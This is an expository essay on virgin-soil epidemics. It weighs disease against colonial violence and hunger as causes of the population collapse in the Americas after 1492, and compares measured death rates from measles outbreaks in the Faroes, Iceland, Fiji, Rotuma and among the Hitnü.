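# Virgin-soil epidemics and the rarity of extinction by disease

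## What is a virgin-soil epidemic?

A virgin-soil epidemic is an epidemic in a population that has had no previous contact with the disease. The most famous cases began after 1492, when ships from the Old World brought smallpox, measles and influenza to the Americas and later to the Pacific islands. Historians also use the term a little more loosely for Iceland, where smallpox returned in 1707 after a long absence and killed about 18,000 of the roughly 50,000 inhabitants within a year, according to the historian of medicine David S. Jones in *Virgin Soils Revisited* (2003). Icelanders had caught smallpox before, but a long enough gap has the same effect as no previous contact, because the people who became immune in the last outbreak have died.

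The standard definition comes from a 1976 article by the American historian Alfred W. Crosby. He defined a virgin-soil epidemic as one in which the population has never encountered the disease before and is "therefore immunologically almost defenseless." A historian with decent records can check whether the population had encountered the disease. The causal claim in "therefore" is much harder to check, because a lack of contact could leave people defenceless in more than one way.

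Crosby was more careful about this than most of those who quote him. According to Jones, he played down genetic weakness and stressed people's circumstances instead: adults who had not had the diseases as children, too little food, and the social chaos of colonisation. He ended the article by reporting that scientists leaned towards the view that Native Americans "have no special susceptibility to Old World diseases" beyond what their environment could account for. The geneticist James Neel had reached much the same view after studying a 1968 measles outbreak among the Yanomami of Venezuela and Brazil. Many people died, but he found no sign of inborn weakness.

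What Crosby could not do was put numbers on any of this. He had a list of factors and no means of telling how much each one mattered. He also shifted. In later work he wrote of an Old World "superman" with genetic as well as acquired adaptations to disease, and of germs as "chiefly responsible for sweeping aside the indigenes", a line that appears in Origins' *Early American Contagions*, an essay on a history website. Writers on both sides of the argument now cite the 1976 article. The label has drifted so far that a review of the genetics, *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas*, uses "Virgin Soil" as the name for the hypothesis that Indigenous Americans had an "innate susceptibility" to colonial diseases, which is the idea Crosby played down. (How much of the collapse after 1492 disease explains at all is a separate dispute.)

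### Three meanings of "no immunity"

Apart from people born with rare immune disorders, everyone can mount a strong defence against viruses and bacteria, so it is literally false that Native Americans had "no immunity", as many writers put it. Jones distinguishes three things the phrase might mean: that people had no antibodies from earlier infections, that they had not inherited resistance, or that hunger, exhaustion and stress had weakened their immune systems. The distinction matters because each problem requires a different remedy.

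Antibodies are part of the adaptive immune system. Each lymphocyte, a kind of white blood cell, carries a randomly built receptor, and among millions of these cells some will happen to fit a new virus. The response to a first infection is slow, but the body reacts much faster to the same virus the next time, often before the person feels ill. Children do not inherit this protection through their genes. Babies get some antibodies through the placenta and breast milk, but these fade.

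In early modern Europe, smallpox and measles circulated all the time, so most people caught them as children, when many viral infections are milder and parents could nurse them. Iceland had too few people for smallpox to circulate continuously, and Icelanders' European ancestry did not help them when the disease struck in 1707. *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) describes the same pattern in small Amazonian societies, where a disease arrives, infects nearly everyone and disappears, and the survivors may all have died by the time it returns.

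If the problem is a lack of antibodies, the remedy is to vaccinate people, or to keep infected visitors away until a vaccine exists. The immunologist Francis Black found that the Yanomami and other isolated Amazonian peoples respond normally to vaccines against measles, mumps, rubella, polio and yellow fever, among others. According to a Gresham College lecture, swift vaccination held down deaths when measles reached the Yanomami in the 1960s. This remedy has limits, because influenza keeps changing and most bacterial infections leave little or no protection. Jones suggests that pneumonia and diarrhoea may have killed more people than smallpox did, and earlier exposure might not have helped much against them.

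Resistance can also be inherited. The textbook case is sickle cell trait, a gene variant that protects its carriers against malaria and became common where malaria was common. If Europeans had such genes against smallpox or measles and Native Americans did not, nobody could have given Native Americans those genes after Europeans arrived. Inherited resistance spreads only over generations, as people who have it survive to raise children more often than people who lack it. Until then, the population depends on keeping the pathogen out or on treatment that works without the gene.

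There is little evidence that inherited vulnerability was the main problem. Smallpox and measles probably reached Europe only in the second or third century AD, and Jones doubts that this left enough time for selection to make Europeans much more resistant by the sixteenth century. Black's vaccine results also count against a general failure of the immune response. Tuberculosis is the best candidate for a real genetic difference because the Yanomami reacted to it unusually, but the researchers admitted that a heavy load of parasites could also explain this. Black preferred a different genetic explanation, which is plausible but so far speculative. Measles can adapt to the immune system of the person it infects, so when people are genetically very similar, it may already be adapted to the next host.

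Malnutrition can also weaken an otherwise healthy immune system. Protein deficiency impairs the body's defences, and a lack of vitamin A raises deaths from measles. Infection makes malnutrition worse, because a sick person needs more food but has less appetite. This can happen even when the disease is familiar and the population is not isolated. Measles killed more than 20% of the soldiers who caught it in the American Civil War, and 40% during the siege of Paris in the Franco-Prussian War. In early 2020, practically everyone lacked antibodies to Covid-19, yet by late May, according to Origins, African Americans were dying of it at 2.4 times the rate of white Americans. A lack of earlier exposure cannot explain that gap.

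Weakened people need food, shelter and nursing, and an end to whatever is driving them from their homes. The evidence for this is unusually direct, because Kim Hill, who co-wrote the Amazonian study, was present within weeks of several first contacts. When a band of 25 Northern Ache in Paraguay made contact in 1978, missionaries and anthropologists fed the sick and injected antibiotics if a chest infection turned into pneumonia. One person died. At Puerto Barra, where a missionary family arrived in 1979 and stayed, none of 35 people died. Among the Yora of Peru, missionaries gave good care for up to six months and then went on leave, and dozens of people died within a few weeks.

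Walker and colleagues cannot say which part of the care kept people alive, because the groups were small, nobody ran a controlled comparison, and antibiotics came along with the food. The success of care also does not prove that a lack of care causes mass death, since nursing helps people with poor inherited resistance too. The Ache presumably had no antibodies to the new diseases, and care did not change their genes, yet with steady care nearly all of them lived. The cases therefore support a narrower conclusion, that in these groups at least, neither a lack of antibodies nor a lack of inherited resistance was enough to cause mass death on its own.

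A lack of antibodies can also cause the hunger and the weakness. If a whole village catches measles in the same fortnight, nobody is well enough to cook or tend the crops. The Aztec account of their sixteenth-century epidemic describes people dying of hunger because "there was no one to take care of another". Measles also suppresses the immune system for a while after the rash has gone. *Extreme mortality during a historical measles outbreak on Rotuma* uses mathematical models to reconstruct a 1911 epidemic on that Pacific island. If measles left people vulnerable to lethal gut infections, that could explain the deaths without assuming that the measles was especially deadly or that the islanders had any genetic weakness. Models without this effect reproduced the overall wave of measles deaths about as well, but the argument for including it is that it gives more believable parameter values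 for measles itself.

### How to measure an epidemic

Three simple quantities help to keep these explanations apart. The attack rate is the share of a population that becomes infected. The case fatality rate is the share of infected people who die. Population mortality is the share of the whole population that dies, and it is the product of the other two:

population mortality = attack rate × case fatality rate

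Suppose a disease infects 95% of a village of 1,000 people and kills 20% of those it infects. Then 950 people are infected and 190 die, or 19% of the village. In a town of the same size, 800 people had the disease as children and are immune. Even if the other 200 all catch it and the same share die, the town loses 40 people, or 4%. An infected person is equally likely to die in either place. The village loses nearly five times as many people only because more of them catch the disease.

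By the same formula, if 36% of Iceland's population died, the case fatality rate was at least 36%, because an attack rate cannot exceed 100%. Smallpox could be that deadly even in populations that had lived with it for centuries. Jones mentions a study of children in India with a case fatality rate of 52%. At that rate, an epidemic would need to infect only about 69% of Icelanders to kill 36% of them. The comparison is rough because the Indian patients were children and the Icelandic ones were of all ages, but Icelanders need not have been unusually frail for so many to die.

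Observers of these epidemics usually recorded deaths but not infections. A typical Amazonian record, as Walker and colleagues describe it, gives something like 32 deaths from measles among 180 people in 1965, a population mortality of 18%. That might mean that everybody caught measles and 18% of them died, or that half of them caught it and 36% of those died. Vaccines and quarantine mostly reduce the attack rate, while food and nursing mostly reduce the case fatality rate, so a relief team would need different supplies in each case.

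The same pathogen can also have different case fatality rates in different epidemics. *Rapid mortality transition of Pacific Islands in the 19th century* reports that over a series of measles epidemics in Fiji, the share of patients who died fell from one epidemic to the next.

The last quantity is the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of new infections that one case causes in a population where everyone is susceptible. *The Failure of R0* gives the usual rule that a disease with an R0 above 1 can invade a population and one with an R0 below 1 dies out. With an R0 of 3, one case leads to three, then nine, then 27, until susceptible people start to run short. Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*, warn that R0 depends on how people live and behave as well as on biology, so it is not a constant of the pathogen.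 It also doesn't measure severity, since a disease can have a high R0 and kill nobody. Most real populations contain many immune people, but a naive population, one with no experience of the pathogen, comes close to the fully susceptible population in the definition.

### Decline and extinction

A population can decline enormously without any single epidemic killing most of it. Three epidemics that each kill 19% leave 53% of the original population if nobody is born in between. A population that shrinks by 3% a year, through some mixture of extra deaths and missing births, loses about 95% in a century. So we can't infer from a 95% decline that any disease killed 95% of those who caught it.

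A species is extinct when its last individual dies, and locally extinct when it disappears from one area but survives in others. The distinction sounds callous when applied to people. The natives of the Bahamas died out after European contact, and although their whole people was lost, in biological terms this was a local extinction because human beings lived on elsewhere. Other peoples fared differently. The Navajo, for example, grew steadily in number after Europeans arrived.

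Populations can recover quickly. Hamilton, Walker and Kesler (2014), in *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America*, used censuses of 238 indigenous populations in Brazil and found that all had suffered heavy mortality during or shortly after contact, but most were growing again within ten years. Because the sample includes only populations that survived, it cannot show how many died out.

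### Two inferences

People draw two lessons from this history. The first is that an unfamiliar kind of attacker devastates its victims because they have no defence prepared against it. The second is that the danger is limited, because the victims almost never die out altogether.

The lesson that unfamiliar diseases are devastating depends on unfamiliarity itself causing the deaths. If hunger and social upheaval caused many of them, as the Ache cases suggest, then a new disease among well-fed people with nurses is much less frightening than Iceland's experience in 1707 implies. The lesson that this devastation has a limit depends on why there were survivors. Diseases may tend to run out of hosts to infect before they have killed everyone, in which case the limit has a cause and we can ask where else that cause applies. Or the survivors may have been lucky, and the census may leave out populations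 that died out.

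## What killed so many people in the Americas after 1492?

No census of the Americas exists for 1492. Estimates of the population run from about 10 million to 120 million, and most estimates of the decline that followed lie between 75% and 95%, according to *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas*. Historians agree that the decline was enormous and that Old World diseases played a large part in it, but disagree about whether the diseases would have killed so many people without the wars, forced labour and hunger that came with them.

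### Counting people without a census

In *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (2019), Koch, Brierley and colleagues gathered 119 published population estimates for different parts of the Americas. The geographers wanted to know whether forest regrowing on abandoned fields had taken enough carbon dioxide out of the air to cool the planet, so they needed to know how many farmers had disappeared.

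Many of the estimates start from documents that colonists wrote decades after contact, such as tribute lists, baptism records and reports of army sizes. To estimate a population from a tribute list, historians have to assume how much each household paid and how many people lived in it. A list of 10,000 baskets of maize implies 20,000 people if each household paid two baskets and had four members, but 60,000 if each paid one basket and had six members. For central Mexico, two historians used tribute records to reach 25.3 million people in 1519. A later scholar worked through the uncertainties in their method and concluded that the population could have been anywhere between 2.2 million and 28 million.

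Archaeologists estimate populations by counting houses, but they have to guess how many were occupied at the same time. They can also apply the population density of one well-studied valley to similar land elsewhere.

Another method is to multiply a colonial census to account for the people who died before anyone counted them. The anthropologist Henry Dobyns put this loss at over 95% and estimated that 112 million people had lived in the whole hemisphere, as Jones explains. A. L. Kroeber, whom Dobyns accused of ignoring these early deaths, had estimated 8.4 million in the 1930s. Citing Dobyns's total as evidence that disease killed 95% of the population is circular, because he assumed the 95% loss when he calculated the total.

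Koch and colleagues combined the regional estimates in every possible way and added them up. The middle result was 60.5 million people, and half of the results fell between 44.8 and 78.2 million. They did not judge the quality of the estimates, so a careless one counts as much as a careful one, and the range tells us how much scholars disagree rather than how wrong they might all be. (*The immunogenetic impact* puts the most widely accepted recent figures higher, at 75 to 100 million.)

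For 1600 they had far less to work with and used 6 million, the median of a handful of estimates. This gives a fall of 54.5 million people, or 90%. Their range of 87% to 92% is too narrow, because it seems to allow for uncertainty about 1492 but not about 1600. Published estimates for the seventeenth century go as high as 14.4 million, which would make the decline from 60.5 million only 76%.

### The case for disease

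The virgin-soil account traces the epidemics to farm animals. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), the geographer Jared Diamond argued that people in Eurasia lived close to their livestock for thousands of years, caught new diseases from them, and kept those diseases circulating in crowded towns. People in the Americas had domesticated llamas and guinea pigs, but no major human disease is known to have come from either. So when the two populations met, diseases spread mostly from Eurasia to the Americas. Crosby and the historian William McNeill had made the case for disease in the 1970s, and Diamond brought it to a much larger audience.

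The best evidence for this account is that epidemics often arrived before the colonists. Smallpox came to Mexico with Hernán Cortés's expedition and reached the Inca empire before its conqueror, Francisco Pizarro. Koch and colleagues cite reports that 30% to 50% of the people in Inca territory died in the late 1520s. The Spanish had not yet taken their land or forced them to work in mines, so colonial rule cannot explain those deaths.

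Supporters also point out that the population collapsed under every kind of colonial government. The historian Noble David Cook argued that it collapsed regardless of which European power was in charge or where. If collapses followed the arrival of Spanish missions, French fur traders and English farmers alike, the likely cause is the diseases they all carried.

### The case against disease alone

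The critics accept that the epidemics were terrible but deny that a lack of immunity is enough to explain the outcome. *Beyond Germs* (2015), a collection of essays edited by Catherine Cameron, Paul Kelton and Alan Swedlund, makes this case for North America. In a review titled *Devastation beyond germs* (2017), the medical geographer Decker highlights the chapter in which Kelton argues that war and colonial violence reduced Cherokee numbers more than smallpox did. Another contributor, Debra Martin, writes of "creeping genocide" in the Southwest, where she thinks colonial policies were a bigger problem for Native groups than epidemics.

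The first of Jones's two main arguments is that Europeans could die at similar rates if their circumstances were bad enough. At Jamestown, in Virginia, 80% of the English colonists died between 1607 and 1625, which Jones blames on malnutrition, deficiency diseases and despair. Smallpox killed nearly 40% of the Union soldiers who caught it in the American Civil War. The Mandans of the northern Plains suffered terribly from smallpox in 1837, but they had been short of food since the previous winter, and cold, wet weather had kept them inside crowded lodges. Crowding raises the attack rate and hunger raises the case fatality rate, so we would expect a catastrophe even without any special vulnerability.

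His other argument is that if vulnerable immune systems had determined the death toll, neighbouring and closely related peoples should have had similar losses, but their losses varied widely. From before contact to its low point, the population fell by as much as 98% on the coast of Peru and by 71% in the Peruvian highlands. The region of Huamanga in Peru lost only 20% of its people between 1532 and 1570. The Maya of Lamanai, under heavy Spanish control, died at a higher rate than the more isolated Maya of Tipu.

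The variation is weaker evidence than it looks, because disease could also produce it. Malaria and yellow fever need mosquitoes, which do better on a hot coast than in the high Andes. Isolation makes people harder to infect as well as harder to exploit. The high baseline also needs explaining, since even the fortunate Peruvian highlands lost about 70% of their people. Jones replies that it might reflect a shared social experience, in which people who were often already malnourished were then conquered. He concedes that "both positions are defensible". *Beyond Germs* doesn't settle the question either. Decker notes that the group would have benefited from demographers and infectious disease experts, and that most of the book's evidence is qualitative. Such evidence can establish that violence mattered, but not what share of the deaths it caused.

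Each side also suspects the other's motives. Critics say that blaming germs excuses the colonists, since nobody intended the epidemics. Some scholars reply that early defenders of Indigenous people played down disease to highlight Spanish cruelty. Both suspicions may be right, but neither is evidence of what people died of.

### Hispaniola

Columbus reached Hispaniola, the island that Haiti and the Dominican Republic now share, in 1492. Historians usually date its first smallpox epidemic to the end of 1518. Most of the population decline may already have happened by then, because a census in 1508 found only 60,000 Indigenous people.

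How bad this was depends on the starting number. Most modern estimates go back to the Dominican friar Bartolomé de las Casas, who reported 4 million people, yet scholars using his report have reached figures from 60,000 to 8 million. Simple arithmetic gives the decline that three of the possible starting points imply:

| People in 1492 | Loss by 1508 | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 40% | 3% |
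| 400,000 | 85% | 11% |
| 4 million | 98.5% | 23% |

(Koch and colleagues give the loss as 85% if Las Casas was right, but that percentage fits a population of 400,000, not 4 million.)

Overwork, hunger and too few births could plausibly shrink a population by 3% a year, but much less plausibly by 23% a year for sixteen years without epidemics or mass killing. So people who disagree about what caused the decline on Hispaniola may really be disagreeing about how many people lived there.

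The evidence from Hispaniola counts against smallpox as the cause of the early decline, but it doesn't rule out other infections. Koch and colleagues date the first outbreak on the island to 1497, without naming the illness. *The immunogenetic impact* describes an argument that smallpox was unlikely to arrive early, because an infected person would stop being infectious before the ship had crossed the Atlantic. The virus could still have crossed if passengers infected one another on the way, and the argument does not apply to every other disease.

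### Central Mexico

Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519. Smallpox followed in 1520 and killed an estimated 30% to 50% of the Indigenous population. The epidemic struck the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, while the Spanish were besieging it, and Jones suggests that the inhabitants might have coped better at another time.

A worse epidemic began in 1545. The Aztecs called it cocoliztli, which means "pest" in Nahuatl, and it returned in 1576. Victims bled heavily, passed dark urine and often died within three or four days. *Ancient DNA insights into pathogens and their hosts* (Blevins, Ávila-Arcos and colleagues, 2025) gives an estimate of 5 to 10 million deaths for the two outbreaks together. Koch and colleagues list a mortality of 80% for the first.

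If central Mexico had 20 million people in 1519 and smallpox killed 40% of them, 12 million remained. If cocoliztli then killed 80% of those, 2.4 million remained. The first comprehensive census, in 1568, implies a population of about 2.7 million, so the two epidemics would explain the entire decline, leaving no deaths to attribute to war or forced labour. But nobody took a census in 1519 or 1545, so historians had to reconstruct the death tolls, and they may have used the same population estimates to do it. The numbers also fit together badly, since 80% of 12 million is 9.6 million deaths, almost the top of the range for both outbreaks.

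The cause of cocoliztli is still uncertain. Vågene, Herbig and colleagues (2018), in *Salmonella enterica genomes from victims of a major sixteenth-century epidemic in Mexico*, searched for pathogen DNA in people from an early colonial burial site. They found Paratyphi C, a type of the bacterium *Salmonella enterica* that causes paratyphoid fever. Another type of the same species causes typhoid, a similar illness. According to *The past, present and future of ancient bacterial DNA*, the DNA came from teeth in a cemetery that historical documents link to the 1545 outbreak.

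Cocoliztli could have been a virgin-soil epidemic if the Spanish brought this bacterium. If it was already in Mexico, the epidemic needs another explanation, such as drought, hunger or dirty water. *The immunogenetic impact* treats it as a local strain. However, *Pan-genome Analysis of Ancient and Modern Salmonella enterica Demonstrates Genomic Stability* reports Paratyphi C in the 800-year-old skeleton of a young woman from Trondheim, Norway, so Europeans had it long before Columbus. *Salmonella enterica from a soldier from the 1652 siege of Barcelona (Spain)* reports the lineage linked to the Mexican epidemic in a soldier of the Spanish army. This is weaker evidence about where the bacterium came from, because by 1652 ships had been crossing the Atlantic in both directions for a century and a half.

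*Salmonella* may not have caused these deaths. Blevins and colleagues mention unpublished finds of the same bacterium in colonial burials unconnected to an epidemic, which suggests it may simply have been common. They also think the symptoms were too sudden and severe for *Salmonella*, and raise the possibility of an introduced virus that causes bleeding. Many such viruses store their genes as RNA, which rarely survives in old bones, so a search for DNA would miss them.

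### New England

The English captain John Smith sailed along the coast of New England in 1614 and found it full of "goodly, strong and well proportioned people". Five years later another captain, Thomas Dermer, found abandoned settlements there. An epidemic had struck in 1616 and 1617, before the Pilgrims founded Plymouth in 1620. Daniel Gookin, a colonist who later interviewed Massachuset survivors, estimated that the epidemic had killed 90% of their people.

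Of the three cases, this one best supports the virgin-soil account. European ships had visited the coast, but there was no colony to seize land, demand labour or let livestock loose in the fields. Jones suggests only that the outcome might have been milder if the disease had come in summer, when food was plentiful, rather than in winter. That may be true, but hungry winters were normal in New England and had not emptied the coast before.

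Gookin's 90% figure rests on the memories of survivors, and nobody knows for certain what the disease was. Swedlund, writing about New England in *Beyond Germs*, warns that historical reports of this kind are suggestive but cannot support firm conclusions about population size. We can be fairly confident that a new disease emptied villages without help from colonists, but not that it killed nine people in ten.

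### What genes and graves can show

When a population shrinks, it loses genetic variety, and geneticists can estimate how severe the crash was from the variety that remains. They express the decline as a change in effective population size, which is roughly the number of people who passed their genes on to later generations. This number is usually much smaller than the number of people alive.

*The immunogenetic impact* reviews several genetic studies of the population decline. One used about 200 ancient and modern samples of mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers, and found that the effective number of women fell by about half around 500 years ago. Others estimated a decline of 96% for the Huilliche–Pehuenche of southern Chile, 94% for the Mixe of Mexico and 57% for the Tsimshian of the Pacific Northwest. These results confirm, without relying on colonists' written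 records, that the collapse was real and widespread. They cannot show the cause, because a population that loses half its people to measles may lose as much genetic variety as one that loses half to war.

Immune genes might give a better clue. If people with a certain gene variant survived smallpox more often, the variant should be more common among their descendants. One study compared ancient and modern people from the Pacific Northwest and found signs that variants of an immune gene called *HLA-DQA1* had once been useful, then became much less common after Europeans arrived. But tests on modern Tsimshian people did not reproduce the signs of selection. Gene variants also become more or less common by chance, especially in small populations, so the population crash itself makes selection harder to detect. Selection has had only about twenty generations to act in the past five hundred years,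 and later marriages with Europeans and Africans also changed how common each variant is. Even a clear result would show only that a disease killed some people more readily than others, not how many people it killed.

According to Smithsonian magazine's *Archaeologists Analyze How Diseases Impacted Indigenous Populations in the Americas*, the bioarchaeologist Alex Garcia-Putnam and colleagues (2026) examined records from the Great Plains, the Pacific Northwest, Mexico, Panama and Peru. Puzzlingly, they found no documented mass burials, or even unusual burials, that anyone has attributed to smallpox in the colonial period.

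Archaeologists may not have found the graves of epidemic victims yet, or so many people may have died at once that nobody was left to bury them. Missionaries also forced Christian burial customs on many communities, which could have changed how people buried their dead. DNA from remains could help identify smallpox, which is a DNA virus, but testing destroys part of the remains, so researchers need the agreement of descendants. In Panama, the soil is often too acidic for DNA to survive. Blevins and colleagues note that nobody has yet recovered a smallpox genome from any epidemic in the Americas.

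Many written accounts describe the deaths, so missing graves are only weak evidence that few people died. They do make the largest estimates harder to check. Smithsonian magazine puts smallpox deaths at 3 to 4 million without giving a source. If 20 million people lived in central Mexico, the epidemic of 1520 alone would have killed at least 6 million, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

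### Why did the population not recover?

If an epidemic kills 30% of a population, 70% remain. A second epidemic of the same severity leaves 49%, a sixth leaves 12%, and a seventh leaves 8%. So if the population does not grow between epidemics, it takes seven of them to reduce it by more than 90%.

Koch and colleagues make a similar calculation with eight diseases, each killing 30%, and get a decline of about 95%. They count smallpox, influenza, measles, typhus, pneumonia, scarlet fever, malaria and yellow fever. The list is a little generous, because Jones reports skeletal evidence of pneumonia in the Americas before Columbus, and malaria could not have spread everywhere. Still, the calculation explains how the decline could go so far beyond the toll of a single epidemic, since someone who survived smallpox had no protection against measles.

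The assumption of no growth matters a great deal. If seven epidemics arrive fifteen years apart and the population grows by 1% a year in between, 20% of the original population remains after the last one, instead of 8%. With growth of 2.4% a year, the population recovers fully before each new epidemic. Many of the Brazilian populations that Hamilton and colleagues studied were growing again within ten years of contact, so recovery was possible in principle.

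Several things could have prevented populations from recovering. A missed planting left a village hungry and weaker when the next disease came. Hunger, displacement and overwork also reduce births. In New England, colonists' livestock overran the crops, and in Mexico sheep ruined farmland. War and slavery killed people directly and separated families. Koch and colleagues also mention the idea that low genetic diversity kept the diseases unusually deadly, but they report no evidence that it did.

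The Black Death killed 30% to 50% of Europeans between 1347 and 1351, about the same share as smallpox killed in Mexico in 1520. Yet Europe had 70 to 88 million people by the early sixteenth century. Europeans had faced one new disease rather than many, and no foreign power had taken their land or marched them off to work. The comparison cannot separate the effects of these two advantages, but it shows that losing a third or more of the population need not lead to a century-long collapse.

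The two accounts are therefore more compatible than the debate makes them seem. New diseases could kill a large share of a population on their own, as they seem to have done in New England and the Inca empire. But for a population to keep falling for a hundred years, something also had to stop it from recovering, and in many places colonial rule did. The famous 90% figure covers a century of epidemics, war and lost births, although a few estimates for single epidemics, such as those for cocoliztli and New England, come close to it.

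### Who survived

Some peoples did cease to exist as communities, including the natives of the Bahamas and the Arawak of Hispaniola. By one estimate, the Arawak population fell from as many as 3.8 million in 1496 to 125 in 1570. Both peoples lived on islands that the Spanish reached early, where it was hard to retreat from the colonists or their diseases.

On the mainland many more peoples survived, often after terrible losses. The Mixe, the Tsimshian and the Huilliche–Pehuenche survive today, so geneticists have been able to study them. In the Upper Xingu region of Brazil, a people who once lived in a large network of towns numbered only about 500 by the 1950s. The Navajo population grew while the neighbouring Hopi struggled, and Jones reports the view that herding helped the Navajo adapt to American settlers. The Guna of Panama moved from the mainland to islands off the Caribbean coast,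 partly because of the epidemics, according to their oral histories.

Scholars have also wrongly assumed that some groups were wiped out when famine had in fact driven them elsewhere, a point Decker credits to George Milner, another contributor to *Beyond Germs*. Even when a community does end, its members may have living descendants. Geneticists estimate that the Indigenous ancestors of today's Puerto Ricans fell to an effective population of fewer than 100 around the time the Spanish arrived, but millions of people still carry their DNA.

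## How deadly were first epidemics when someone counted the dead?

Nobody took a census of the Americas before the epidemics arrived, but some later outbreaks struck places where officials knew roughly how many people lived there. Measles is the best disease to compare because its rash is easy to recognise and one infection usually protects a person for life, so historians can often work out who had caught it before. Hardly anyone had caught it before the outbreaks in the Faroe Islands in 1846, Fiji in 1875 and Rotuma in 1911. The Faroes lost about 2% of their people, Rotuma 13% and Fiji more than 20%, so lack of earlier exposure alone does not explain how many died.

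### Measles in five populations

The best counts come from the Faroes, a group of seventeen inhabited islands in the North Atlantic. A cabinetmaker brought measles there from Copenhagen in the spring of 1846. The last outbreak had been in 1781. The Danish physician Peter Ludwig Panum traced the disease through 52 villages, as he describes in *Observations Made During the Epidemic of Measles on the Faroe Islands*. He met 98 old people who had caught measles in 1781, and none of them caught it again. As far as he could tell, old people who had missed that outbreak caught it whenever they were exposed.

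About 1,500 islanders escaped because they kept away from the sick. The local doctors at first believed that measles travelled through the air from village to village, so they saw no point in isolation. Old people who remembered the 1781 epidemic knew that isolation worked and organised quarantines themselves. Fifteen places, with about 1,100 inhabitants in total, kept the disease out.

An editor of the English translation later estimated that 6,100 of the 7,864 islanders caught measles and 170 died. This gives an attack rate of 78%, a case fatality rate of 2.8% and a population mortality of 2.2%. Most of the 170 are excess deaths, meaning deaths above the islands' normal number, so they include people who died of complications. About 15 in every 1,000 islanders died in an ordinary year, so measles killed roughly as many people as normally died in a year and a half.

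Infants and the old died at the highest rates. The editor's figures imply that measles killed 29% of infected babies under one and 16% of infected people over eighty, but fewer than 1 in 250 of those infected between the ages of one and 29. Young adults who had never been exposed to measles nearly all survived it. The rates for the old are probably too low, because the editor seems to have assumed that the same share of every age group caught measles, although some of the old were immune.

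Measles also reached Iceland in 1846. Shanks, Waller and colleagues (2015), in *Age-specific measles mortality during the late 19th–early 20th centuries*, count 1,862 excess deaths among 58,677 Icelanders, or 3.2%. When measles returned in 1882, it killed 2.3% of the population. By then most people over 36 were presumably immune, and if we leave out that age group, mortality was 3.3%. So Iceland's losses fell because fewer people could catch measles, and the disease seems to have been about as dangerous as before to those who could.

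Fiji's epidemic was much deadlier. Its king, Cakobau, visited Sydney to complete the handover of his country to Britain, and his party brought measles home. *Rapid mortality transition of Pacific Islands in the 19th century* reports that more than a fifth of indigenous Fijians died in four months. *‘Microcosm of the Pacific’*, a history of Fiji's colonial medical school, puts the figure at nearly a quarter. These percentages are less reliable than the Faroese ones because the earliest population count in the first study dates from 1879, four years after the epidemic. Neither source gives the number of infections, but at least a fifth of those infected must have died.

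The Hitnü, a hunter-gatherer people near Colombia's border with Venezuela, may have fared even worse. In about 1962 a rancher persuaded some 300 of them to leave their scattered forest camps and settle together beside his house. Measles arrived two years later and killed at least 100, according to Amaya-Castellanos, Lobo-Guerrero and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemia (romé) de sarampión entre los Hitnü (Arauca, Colombia, 1964)*. There are no death records, so this number is based on what survivors, settlers and doctors remembered. The survivors burned the village and went back to the forest.

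| Epidemic | Attack rate | Case fatality rate | Population mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faroe Islands, 1846 | 78% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Iceland, 1846 | unknown | at least 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Fiji, 1875 | unknown | at least 20% | over 20% |
| Rotuma, 1911 | about 96% (modelled) | about 14% (modelled) | 13–14% |
| Hitnü, 1964 | nearly everyone, by survivors' accounts | at least 33% | at least 33% |

Almost all of the gap between the Faroes and Fiji must come from the case fatality rate rather than the attack rate. If every Faroese had caught measles and died at the same rate as those who were infected, the islands would have lost 2.8% of their people instead of 2.2%. An infected Fijian was at least seven times as likely to die as an infected Faroese.

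### Two waves of deaths on Rotuma

Rotuma is a small Pacific island, 646 km north of Fiji's capital. After the disaster of 1875, officials posted a doctor there to check new arrivals for disease. The doctor was on leave when two people with measles landed on 29 January 1911.

The island's records give the cause of each death. People in the first wave died of measles alone, while those in a later, overlapping wave died of measles together with diarrhoea or an inflamed bowel. In *Extreme mortality during a historical measles outbreak on Rotuma*, Susie Cant and colleagues asked whether measles had killed the people in the second wave directly, or had suppressed their immune systems and let something else kill them.

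There is good evidence that measles suppresses immunity. British children who had measles between 1990 and 2014 caught other infections more often than similar children who had not had measles. The difference was largest in the first month and lasted up to five years. On Rotuma, old tuberculosis infections also seem to have flared up after measles.

The researchers built three models. Each divides the 2,401 people on Rotuma into groups, such as susceptible, infectious and recovered, and calculates how many move from one group to the next over time. In the measles-only model, people incubate the virus for about eight days, are infectious for about seven, and then recover or die. The other two models add a period of weak immunity after measles, during which a second infection can kill. In the new-microbe model, the second infection arrives at the same time as measles, and nobody on the island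 has been exposed to it before. In the resident-microbe model, it comes from microbes, most likely gut bacteria, that were already on the island and are normally harmless.

The researchers then searched for the values that best reproduced the recorded deaths:

| Estimate | Measles only | New microbe | Resident microbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 of measles | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Case fatality rate of measles itself | 13.9% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
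| Average period of weak immunity | none | 22 days | 10 days |
| Case fatality rate of the second infection in that period | none | 60% | 14% |

We can check the measles-only column by hand. In a simple epidemic among fully susceptible people, the share z who eventually catch the disease satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−R0 × z)

With an R0 of 3.3, z, the share of the population infected, is about 96%. Multiplying that by a case fatality rate of 13.9% gives a population mortality of 13.3%, close to the actual figure. If measles acted alone, it must have killed about one in seven of the people it infected, but if immune suppression contributed to the deaths, measles itself need only have killed about one in 36.

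The records can't show which model is right. All three reproduce the total number of deaths per day about equally well. Comparing deaths with and without bowel disease would be a better test, but the measles-only model doesn't distinguish between them. The new-microbe model fits the two waves slightly better than the resident-microbe model, but it assumes an unidentified second germ that nobody recorded. The register also lists only deaths, so a second infection that killed six of the ten people it infected would leave the same entries as one that killed six of forty.

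So the case for immune suppression depends on which numbers are believable. A case fatality rate of 2.8% is close to the average of 2.4% in low-income countries in recent decades, and 13.9% is far above it. This comparison is reasonable, but it assumes that measles on Rotuma behaved like measles today, which is part of what we want to find out. The R0 values help less because all three are low for measles. Researchers often assume an R0 of at least 12, although an estimate from a district of small villages in Senegal was 4.6.

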